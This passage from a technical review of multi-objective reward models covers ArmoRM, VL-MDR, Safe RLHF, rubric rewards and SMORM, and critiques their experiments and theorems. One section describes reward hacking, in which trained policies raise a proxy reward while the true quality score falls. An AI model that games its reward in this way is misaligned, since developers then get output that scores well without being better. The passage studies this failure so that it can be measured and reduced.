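Fan and colleagues used correct labels to rescale the scores so that, on every criterion, failing answers averaged 0 and passing answers averaged 1. This lowered the share of answer groups that the total score ranked entirely by the number of criteria met, from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on the other. The share fell partly because rescaling divides each score by the criterion's gain, the difference between its passing and failing averages, and dividing by a small gain magnifies noise. If a criterion has a gain of 5 and a typical error of 5, the rescaled error is as large as the difference between passing and failing. Reducing each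 score to yes or no did much worse, at 31.4% on the first dataset, because it produces many ties.

Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead. Their method estimates typical low and high scores from the current group of answers and clips all scores to that range, so no criterion can contribute more than a fixed amount to the difference between two answers. They report that this method had the best ranking accuracy of those they compared. But the ranking they treat as correct weights every criterion equally, so the experiment does not test how to choose weights when some criteria matter more.

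### ArmoRM

One set of weights rarely suits every prompt. Safety should count heavily for a question about poisons but hardly at all for help with algebra. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network, called a gate, to predict the weights from the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, combines the two main losses in this report by fitting its scores to attribute ratings with regression and training the gate with a Bradley-Terry loss on overall labels. They built it in four steps.

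1. They took the backbone of a scalar reward model that several of them had earlier helped to train from Llama-3 8B with the Bradley-Terry loss, and froze its weights.
2. They added a linear layer with 19 outputs and fitted it by regression to ratings from eight datasets. Since the datasets used different scales, they converted all ratings to the range from 0 to 1. An answer with ratings on only some attributes contributed a loss only for those. Helpfulness ratings from two datasets stayed separate, because different judges had followed different instructions.
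3. They corrected for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with the verbosity score, so they subtracted a multiple of verbosity from each, chosen to bring its rank correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.
4. They trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs, with the backbone and the regression layer fixed.

The gate reads the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

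$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $r_i$ is the score on attribute $i$, $g_i$ its weight and $\lambda_i$ the size of its length correction. The gate's loss is $-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(R_c - R_r)\bigr)$, with a scaling factor $\beta$ that starts at 100 and changes during training. The factor is necessary because the rewards differ so little. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a toolkit for examining reward models, gives average differences of 0.02 to 0.10 between paired answers for ArmoRM, compared with 4 to 10 for Skywork, a scalar reward model. Without $\beta$, a difference of 0.05 would mean a 51.2% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. With $\beta$ at 100, the chance is 99.3%.

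The gate does not take the answers as input, so all answers to one prompt get the same weights. Within a prompt, ArmoRM is therefore still a weighted sum that trades one dimension against another at a fixed rate, and only that rate changes between prompts. If longer answers in the reference dataset were longer because they were more helpful, subtracting verbosity to correct for length also removes some of the reward for helpfulness, along with the reward for padding.

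ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. These scores include a fifth category at half weight, so they do not match the four-category averages given earlier. The reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and the difficult chat score from 65.1 to 76.8, while the ordinary chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit both the attribute scores and the gate. However, they report no results for a version with fixed weights or for a Bradley-Terry model retrained on the gate's preference pairs, so some of the gain may come from those pairs.

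### VL-MDR

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also predicts weights from the prompt, but trains the dimension scores with a ranking loss. Its model, VL-MDR, judges answers to questions about images. It scores 21 dimensions, including object counting, geometry and privacy, and uses only the three that seem most relevant to each question.

The researchers collected about 414,000 preference pairs from seven existing datasets and had three large vision-language models relabel them. Each model picked the three dimensions that mattered most for the question, and the researchers kept this choice only when the models agreed. The models then graded both answers from 0 to 10 on the three dimensions, named a winner or a tie on each, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers kept a pair only if all three overall verdicts matched the original label, which left about 321,000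 pairs.

VL-MDR uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its backbone and adds three small networks. The first reads the vector at the end of the question and estimates how relevant each dimension is. The second reads the same vector and assigns a weight to each of the three most relevant dimensions, so that the weights add up to 1. The third reads the vector at the end of the answer and produces 21 scores. The reward is

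$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k \in T(x)} \alpha_k(x)\,\sigma\bigl(s_k(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of three selected dimensions, $\alpha_k$ the weight of dimension $k$ and $s_k$ the answer's score on it. All other dimensions count for nothing.

Training uses a hinge loss in place of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $\delta$ be A's score minus B's, and let $y$ be 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie:

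$$\ell(\delta, y) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ 0.3 - y\delta) & \text{if } y \neq 0 \\ \delta^2 & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

If A wins and leads by 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Once A leads by 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. If the label is a tie and A leads by 0.2, the loss is 0.04, which pulls the two scores together.

The hinge loss largely avoids the scale problem. The average loss is lowest when A leads by 0.3, whether 60% or 90% of labels favour A. A dimension with consistent labels therefore gets no larger score differences than a dimension with noisy ones. However, the size of a difference no longer indicates how sure the labellers were.

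The full objective adds three losses with equal weight. One trains the relevance estimates, another averages the hinge loss over the three labeled dimensions, and the last applies the hinge loss to the difference in total reward. The last is much harder to reduce to zero because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4. If A leads by 0.3 on all three dimensions, its total reward leads by at most 0.075. The dimension losses are then zero, but the overall loss keeps pushing each selected score in the overall winner's favor. Like ReWorld's loss on the total, it does this even on dimensions where the judges preferred the other answer.

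Unlike the ReWorld study, VL-MDR's ablation includes a scalar model trained on the same 200,000 pairs as the other versions. The table below gives each version's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers to image questions, over all items and as the average of its three categories.

| Version | Dimensions | Dimension labels | Gate | All items | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
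| Scalar | 1 | No | No | 64.55 | 60.87 |
| 21 heads without dimension labels | 21 | No | Yes | 68.72 | 65.94 |
| Coarse dimensions | 7 | Yes | Yes | 67.12 | 64.20 |
| 21 heads without the gate | 21 | Yes | No | 69.77 | 68.51 |
| VL-MDR | 21 | Yes | Yes | 70.81 | 69.96 |

VL-MDR beats the scalar version by 6.3 points over all items. Replacing the scalar output with 21 heads and a gate, without ranking labels for the dimensions, gains 4.2 of these points, and adding the labels gains the other 2.1. On the category average, the labels account for 4.0 of the 9.1 points. The more flexible output layer therefore contributes more than the labels on both measures.

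Accuracy peaked when the gate selected three dimensions and fell when it selected more. Chen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant dimensions add noise. The training labels also cover exactly three dimensions per question, so selecting any other number would have matched the model's training less closely.

Trained on all the data, VL-MDR scored 73.06 over all items, 0.08 points above the scalar model Skywork-VL-Reward, though it led by 3 points on the category average. On another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, it had the highest overall accuracy of the open reward models compared, at 69.0%. However, its accuracy on safety was only 51.2%, while a rival reached 92.9%. A gate that leaves out the safety dimensions would produce this kind of failure, because unselected dimensions have no influence on the reward. The paper does not test whether that happened.

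Before filtering, all three of the judges' dimension labels matched the overall verdict in 64.3% of pairs. The share of ties ranged from 0.7% on geometry to 44.7% on recognising celebrities, so the squared term in the loss matters far more for some heads than for others. Chen and colleagues also used VL-MDR to choose preference pairs for training another model with DPO. On four benchmarks, that model matched or slightly outscored one trained on pairs chosen by Skywork-VL-Reward, by at most 0.3 points.

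### Thresholds and constraints

With a weighted sum, a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score, so a dangerous answer can still earn a high reward. Developers who want to prevent this can set a limit on the safety score instead of giving it a weight.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes such a rule for Meta's chat models. Meta trained two reward models, one on helpfulness comparisons and one on safety comparisons, each with the margin form of the Bradley-Terry loss. This amounts to a per-dimension ranking loss for language models, with a separate network for each dimension. Meta suspected that the tension between the two aims would confuse a single model, which would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank answers. Each model was more accurate than the other on its own test set. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety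 model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the helpfulness model scored 62.8% and the safety model 64.5%. The gap on safety is small, perhaps because the helpfulness model was also trained on safety data.

During PPO, the reward came from one model at a time:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, both between 0 and 1. Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardised it, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

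The rule makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward is 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16. Raising the safety score further doesn't change the reward. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so a blunt refusal and a careful, useful reply get the same reward if they are equally safe.

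A threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure. When Meta checked its 0.15 threshold on its safety test set, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Any unsafe answer that the threshold misses on an untagged prompt receives its full helpfulness score.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave the safety score a proper zero. Their crowdworkers marked every answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked pairs of answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A second network, the cost model, learned which answer was more harmful, with an extra term for each answer:

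$$L = -\log \sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log \sigma(s_w C_w) - \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

$C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ the cost of the other one. Each $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The extra terms treat every answer as if labellers had compared it with an imaginary answer of cost 0, on the border between safe and unsafe. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.127 to the loss, while a safe answer with the same cost adds 2.127. With these terms, adding a constant to every cost changes the loss, so a cost above 0 means "unsafe" on any prompt.

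Ideally, every answer's cost would be at or below 0. That is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. An acceptable average can still include bad cases. For example, one answer with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1 average 0.

The developer chooses the limit on average cost. To apply it, training maximises $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ along the way, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below. Suppose a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, while full instructions for something harmful have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the instructions score 2 and the refusal scores 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the instructions score 1 and the refusal scores 2, so training favours the refusal.

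Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other. In GPT-4 evaluations, weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight. An untested fixed weight might still match the adjustable one, since the seven values were widely spaced.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF training with new comparisons, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. However, meeting the limit on average harm for one set of prompts doesn't ensure that the model will meet it on another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes a method that bounds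 the probability of failing to meet it.

### Criteria for each prompt and judges that weigh them

A language model acting as a judge can use a different list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt, which a fixed set of heads cannot do. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train a policy on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The method trains no reward model, so it uses neither a ranking loss nor a regression.

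Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a GPT-4o mini judge checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10.

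In their example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The rubric's two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending a safe dose of about 150 mEq. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the safe dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that meets both essential criteria, avoids the pitfall and meets only one important criterion scores 3.6 out of 5.3, or 0.68. The weighted average therefore ranks the answer without the safe dose higher.

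*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation and examines an alternative in which an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. If the two essential criteria form such a group, the answer without the safe dose drops to 3.3 out of 5.3, or 0.62, and loses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats any such total as a proxy objective, which the policy can raise without improving in the way the rubric's writer intended.

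A judge that grades the whole answer can treat a missing dose as disqualifying without an explicit rule. The implicit version gave the best results overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. In relative terms, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench (clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions), compared with a judge that graded answers without a rubric. Using one generic, equally weighted rubric for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

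Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with a judge that was given a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with them gave 35.9%. The importance labels made little difference. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. On this evidence, covering a wide range of relevant criteria matters more than weighting them precisely.

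A judge's single grade doesn't show how much weight each dimension received. An explanation may not help much, because a judge can name one quality as decisive when its choice depended on another. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that write a critique before choosing the better of two answers. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A critique counted as flawed if it did not match the main points of a human one, so some of these may have been sound but made different points.

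### Who sets the weights, and what users can change

With fixed weights, the developer sets the trade-off and anyone can read it. Peng and colleagues chose their weights for robot videos, while the HelpSteer2 researchers searched for weights that did well on a benchmark. ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from the overall labels in ten datasets, so the labellers set the trade-off, following the instructions they were given. If those labellers disagreed about brevity, the gate learns a compromise, much as a scalar reward model does. VL-MDR's weights come from overall labels that three AI judges confirmed. In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses a limit, which is easier to justify to outsiders than a weight of 0.8. For rubrics, a language model assigned the importance labels and the researchers chose the number for each label.

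Users can change the trade-off without retraining if the separate scores remain available. Someone who wants a quick answer can replace weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.6, and best-of-n sampling will then return B instead of A. This also works for models with a gate, because the gate comes after the scores. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) takes pairs of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores, such as honesty and verbosity, and mixes them with its own weights. With a judge, the user can edit the rubric, but the effect on the grade is hard to predict.

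A policy is less flexible than a reward model. Once reinforcement learning has trained a policy on one set of dimension weights, new weights change its answers only through more training or some control at inference time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes the second approach, keeping the language model frozen and balancing reward against cost during generation. Neither approach can add a quality that no head scores, so a user of the two-headed model in the example could ask for any mix of correctness and brevity, but not for a more polite answer.

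## Training overall and attribute scores in one model

The strongest HelpSteer2 model learned from attribute ratings first and overall labels afterwards, but a network can also learn from both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train such a network, the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. It learns its overall score with a Bradley-Terry loss and its attribute scores by regression, so it has no ranking loss on individual attributes. They combine the two because overall labels are plentiful, while careful attribute ratings are scarce, and a model trained only on a small set of ratings tends to be weak.

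### One backbone and two losses

SMORM has a single language model as its backbone. A linear head with weights $w_S$ turns the backbone's final vector $f(x,y)$ into an overall score, and a second linear head with weights $W_M$ turns the same vector into one score per attribute. Training minimises the sum of two averages, one over comparisons and one over rated answers:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert W_M^\top f(x',y') - g \bigr\rVert^2$$

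Here $g$ is the list of ratings for answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$. The two terms need not share any prompts or answers, so a developer can combine a large collection of overall comparisons with a small set of ratings from elsewhere.

As with separate ranking losses, training on each label updates only that label's head and the shared backbone. If training on correctness ratings leads the backbone to represent factual errors, the overall head can use that feature too.

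The two losses have equal weight by default, but they do not influence training equally. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss never exceeds 1 for either score, whereas the gradient of a squared error is twice the error. An attribute score that is 3 points off on a 0 to 4 scale therefore has a gradient of 6. If the developer first divides all ratings by 4, that gradient falls to 1.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the attribute loss. Each head outperformed a model trained only on that head's loss, except that the attribute head did slightly worse at a weight of 0.01 and the overall head did slightly worse at 10.

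A developer can get a reward from SMORM in three ways: the overall score alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or an average over both heads (SMORM-M). In SMORM-M, one head can outweigh the other because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed range, while the attribute scores stay near the rating scale. For example, if two answers differ by 4 in overall score and by 0.3 in mean attribute score, and the heads are weighted equally, the overall head contributes 93% of the difference in reward.

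### Accuracy on RewardBench

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used two training sets. The smaller one combines 40,000 overall comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, with about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2. The larger one combines 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback with 240,000 GPT-rated answers from UltraFeedback. The table gives average accuracy over the four RewardBench categories, as reported in the paper's first version from July 2025.

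| Base model | Data | Scalar model | SMORM, overall head | Attribute model | SMORM, attribute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Larger | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Smaller | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Larger | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Both heads beat their separately trained counterparts in every row. The attribute mean gains the most, up to 13.9 points with Mistral 7B on the smaller data, where it overtakes the overall head. With Gemma 2B on the smaller data, the overall head's safety accuracy rose from 66.2 to 81.1, which accounts for more than half of that head's total gain. The same head scored 44.1 on difficult chat, which is still worse than guessing.

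The table cannot show whether comparisons or ratings are the better training signal. In the first row, the scalar model was trained on 40,000 comparisons and the attribute model on half as many rated answers to other prompts, so the 8.4-point gap between them combines the effects of the loss, the labels and the amount of data. SMORM was also trained on both datasets, while each baseline was trained on only one. A scalar model trained on Unified-Feedback plus comparisons derived from HelpSteer2 would show how much of SMORM's gain comes from the extra data, but the paper does not include one.

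A smaller experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, comes closer to isolating the effect of the losses. The researchers averaged each answer's attribute ratings and used the averages to decide which of two answers was better, so the overall labels added no new information. On HelpSteer2, the attribute model scored 51.3 alone, and SMORM's attribute mean scored 56.8. On UltraFeedback, the attribute mean rose from 50.0 to 56.3, and the overall head scored 56.4, against 52.9 for a scalar model. Extra data cannot explain these gains, so adding a Bradley-Terry loss to ratings seems to help. But random guessing would score 50, so the experiment mostly shows joint training improving models that had learned very little. Regression on HelpSteer2 can do much better: Ahrabian and colleagues reached 83.2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

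Most of the scalar baselines in the main comparison come from the earlier paper that introduced GRM. This method trains a reward model to keep generating text while it learns to score answers, which is meant to preserve general features from pretraining. SMORM's overall head beats the best GRM variant by 1.5 and 1.3 points with Gemma 2B, and by 1.4 and 0.3 points with Mistral 7B.

Leads of this size are hard to trust because scores for the same baseline vary between papers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports its own results for several of these baselines with Gemma 2B and Unified-Feedback. On the smaller set, plain Bradley-Terry training scores 61.1, compared with 64.2 in the earlier results. A version with label smoothing, which makes the model less confident, scores 65.8, compared with 61.1 earlier.

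On a second set of tests, SMORM's lead over GRM depends even more on which paper's figures are used. On HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report scores of 83.2 for SMORM's overall head, 79.6 for GRM and 73.4 for the scalar baseline after training on the larger set of comparisons. The later paper reports 83.3 for GRM, which removes SMORM's lead. On pairs from MT-Bench, it reports 76.2 for GRM, above SMORM's 73.4. The differences between the two papers' GRM scores are smaller than SMORM's advantage over plain scalar training, but not smaller than its advantage over GRM. The later paper did not test SMORM, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

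These benchmarks are also only indirect evidence that SMORM improves attribute scoring, because they measure how often the mean of the attribute scores picks the better answer overall. A correctness head that began to track general quality could raise that figure while scoring correctness less accurately. Testing the heads on held-out attribute ratings would measure attribute scoring directly.

### Comparisons with larger models

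*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, published at ICLR 2026, still claims in its abstract that joint training enables a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter one. The first version bases this claim on RewardBench scores of 89.0 for SMORM and 88.8 for NVIDIA's Llama-3-70B reward model. This 0.2-point lead is well within the benchmark's sampling error. Both models were trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller one was also trained on 40,000 overall comparisons.

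The 89.0 comes partly from a gate like ArmoRM's, which the researchers added for this comparison and which learns to set the attribute weights for each prompt. With the same base model and datasets, the plain attribute mean scored 79.9, so the gate accounts for 9.1 points, nearly as large a gain as the second loss had made to the attribute scores themselves. Accuracy on difficult chat rose from 61.8 to 80.5 with the gate.

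The same table in the first version lists 93.7 as the average for Nemotron-4-340B, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model. The correct average is 92.0, which another table in the paper gives. The average seems to have been entered in the first column, which is for ordinary chat. That would have moved each category score one column to the right and put the reasoning score, 93.7, in the average column. In the correct columns, the category scores are 95.8, 87.1, 91.5 and 93.7, and their mean is 92.0. The correction reduces Nemotron's lead over the 7-billion-parameter version of SMORM from 4.7 to 3.0 points.

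An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with a gate, trained on HelpSteer2 and 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork project, scored 90.4 on this four-category average. ArmoRM scored the same, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues emphasise that ArmoRM used 15.9 times as much data. The paper lists Skywork's own scalar reward model, built on Llama 3.1 at the same size, at 93.1, so a single Bradley-Terry score still did better on this benchmark than the gated attribute scores.

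### Tests of reward hacking

Benchmark accuracy does not show what happens when a policy is optimized to produce high-scoring answers. To test this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also measured quality with a "gold" reward model that the policy did not train on, a Mistral-7B network trained on all of Unified-Feedback. A training reward that rises while the gold score falls is a sign of reward hacking.

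For PPO, they trained Gemma 2B on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback without the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, they took 1,000 held-out prompts and raised n from 1 to 405. Picking the best of more answers moves the output distribution further from the original policy. They measured the distance as

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0 for one answer and 5.0 for 405.

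In the familiar condition, the reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, so the policy's prompts resembled their training data. During PPO, the gold score under the scalar model rose slowly and then fell, although the training reward kept rising. Under GRM, the gold score rose faster at first but also fell later. Under SMORM, it rose throughout, whether the reward came from the overall head alone or from both heads. In best-of-n sampling with Gemma 2B, the gold score fell for the scalar model as n increased, levelled off for GRM and kept rising for SMORM.

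In the unfamiliar condition, the reward models learned from Skywork's comparisons, while the policy still answered Unified-Feedback prompts. The researchers added two more baselines for this condition. *ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and discards the length score before reinforcement learning. The other baseline combines the scores of a separate scalar model and attribute model.

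With Gemma 2B as the base of every reward model, GRM improved the gold score in PPO but lowered it in best-of-n sampling, and ODIN did the opposite. The combined pair of models outperformed GRM and ODIN in both tests. In best-of-n sampling, however, the pair did worse than the scalar model alone, probably because the attribute model was weak. For example, if the scalar model correctly scores one answer 0.5 higher than another, but the attribute model wrongly scores it 0.8 lower, the sum favors the wrong answer. Sampling hundreds of answers makes such mistakes more likely to decide the result, because an unusually overrated answer has more chances to appear.

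These results also imply that the plain scalar model beat GRM and ODIN in that best-of-n test. This seems to conflict with the paper's hypothesis that training only on overall labels leaves a reward model especially vulnerable on unfamiliar prompts. SMORM did best in both tests, and its overall head alone performed about as well as the average of both heads. The researchers say this is because the shared backbone contains knowledge of the attributes, but the overall head may also have dominated the average because its scores had a wider range.

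With Mistral 7B as the base, neither the scalar model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM led GRM by more than it did on familiar prompts. The unfamiliar condition also had four times as many comparisons, from a different source, so the two conditions are better treated as separate tests than as a measurement of how unfamiliar prompts affect a reward model.

The gold model is a learned reward model with errors of its own. In the familiar condition, it shares training data with the models under test, and they may share its biases, such as a bias toward long answers. A comparison judged by GPT-4o gives some outside support. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with SMORM's overall head to the one trained with the scalar model 75.7% of the time on the smaller dataset and 71.3% on the larger. Against GRM, the win rates were 69.5% and 65.7%. However,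 GPT-4o was instructed to consider depth and level of detail, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

The researchers also used SMORM's attribute head to track how answers changed during PPO on unfamiliar prompts. With the scalar reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's overall score as the reward, all five rose. A developer could use attribute scores this way to notice when a policy's answers are getting longer but not better. The result is partly circular as evidence for SMORM, because the head that measured the improvement shares a backbone with the head that supplied the reward.

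### What the theorems establish

The paper's first theorem links the overall score to the attribute scores. Its proof takes the best linear heads for a given backbone and writes each attribute score $r_k$ as a multiple of the overall score $r_s$ plus a remainder:

$$r_k(x,y) = \beta_k\, r_s(x,y) + e_k(x,y)$$

The multiple $\beta_k$ is positive if attribute $k$ tends to rise with overall preference. Averaging over the attributes gives

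$$\bar r(x,y) \geq c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean attribute score, $c$ is the mean of the $\beta_k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the size of the average remainder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a high overall score ensures a respectable level of fine-grained quality.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the mean attribute score, but a higher lower bound does not guarantee a higher mean. The same argument gives an upper bound of $c\,r_s + \varepsilon$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an answer with an overall score of 2 can have a mean attribute score anywhere from 0 to 2, and an answer with an overall score of 1 can have a mean from −0.5 to 1.5. The first might average 0.5 and the second 1.2, which reverses their order. The lower bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which requires the attribute heads to carry little information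 beyond the overall score, although developers usually add attribute scores to get that extra information.

The theorem assumes that the attributes' correlations with overall preference sum to at least zero. This is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but the sum can be positive even when one attribute conflicts with the others. Suppose $\beta_k$ is 0.8 for correctness, 0.5 for clarity and −0.6 for brevity. The mean, $c$, is 0.233, so the assumption holds. If the overall score rises by 1 and the remainders stay the same, the mean attribute score rises by 0.233 but the brevity score falls by 0.6, so the bound does not protect a user who wants short answers.

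The proof also does not compare joint training with separate training. It assumes only two heads that read the same features, so it would apply equally to heads on a frozen backbone. It also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that the best head would point in the same direction under either loss, which is not generally true. For example, if each pair of answers differs on just one of two features, and the first feature predicts the winner 90% of the time and the second 60%, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the features weights of 2.20 and 0.405, a ratio of 5.4. Squared error gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.

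The second theorem does address joint training, using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings and comparisons together provide more information about the backbone's parameters than either provides alone. With enough data, more information means less random error in the estimates, so according to the theorem, both heads have a lower mean squared error than they would if trained separately.

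The argument assumes that one set of backbone parameters is correct for both kinds of label, so it leaves out conflicts in shared layers, where training on one dimension damages the features another needs. The paper uses the positive correlation between attributes and overall preference to show that the gain is strictly positive, but each term it adds is a squared product of two gradients, which is positive whether the gradients agree or oppose each other. The calculation therefore does not distinguish helpful attributes from conflicting ones. The theorem also does not cover the paper's own test with an attribute weight of 10, in which the overall head did worse than a scalar model.

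A lemma connects mean squared error (MSE) to ranking by limiting the error in a predicted preference probability to $\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$. The earlier pair, with true values of 3 and 2 and predicted scores of 2.4 and 2.6, has an MSE of 0.36 and therefore a limit of 0.212. Its true probability is 0.731 and its predicted one is 0.450, so the error is 0.281, which exceeds the limit. The limit holds on average if the errors for the two answers are unrelated, but here one score is too low and the other too high. A limit of $\tfrac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, or 0.30 here, holds without that assumption. It still does not ensure the right order, because this pair satisfies it and the worse answer scores higher.

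### Verbosity in the average

SMORM-L takes an unweighted mean of the attribute scores, so a higher score on any attribute raises the result. HelpSteer2's attributes include verbosity and complexity, which describe an answer's style. A concise answer rated 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity has a mean of 2.4. A padded answer rated 2, 2, 4, 2 and 4 on the same attributes scores higher, with a mean of 2.8, although it is less helpful and less correct. A gate can reduce the weight on verbosity, but a gate like ArmoRM's has non-negative weights, so it cannot penalize verbosity.

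Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined style on RM-Bench, where the attribute mean with Mistral 7B rose from 52.0 to 64.4 on the smaller dataset. They say ordinary attribute models are weak partly because long correct answers incur a style penalty. Such a penalty would require a negative weight on verbosity, which some tuned reward models have but a plain mean does not.

Their other explanation is more convincing. When two answers have the same style, their complexity and verbosity scores should be about equal, and any difference is noise that can outweigh a real difference in correctness. Joint training reduced the variance of these differences from 1.29 to 0.11 for complexity and from 0.55 to 0.08 for verbosity. The correct answer's average lead on the correctness score grew from 0.00 to 0.43.

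The same measurements suggest a problem with the verbosity head. In RM-Bench's easy condition, the right answer is the detailed one, so it should score higher on verbosity, but after joint training it scored 0.30 lower on average. In the hard condition, the right answer is the concise one, and it scored 0.33 higher. Either the head had learned to score short answers higher, or the published table has the sign reversed. The complexity scores moved in the expected directions. If the verbosity head did reverse, the attribute mean would have improved because the "verbosity" score no longer measured verbosity.

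### Joint models with a second ranking loss

HelpSteer2's ratings can also be converted into preference labels for each attribute, so a Bradley-Terry loss per attribute could replace SMORM's regression. Training both versions on the same answers would show whether the benefit requires absolute ratings or whether any supervision on separate attributes is enough. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not run this comparison, and related models provide only partial evidence.

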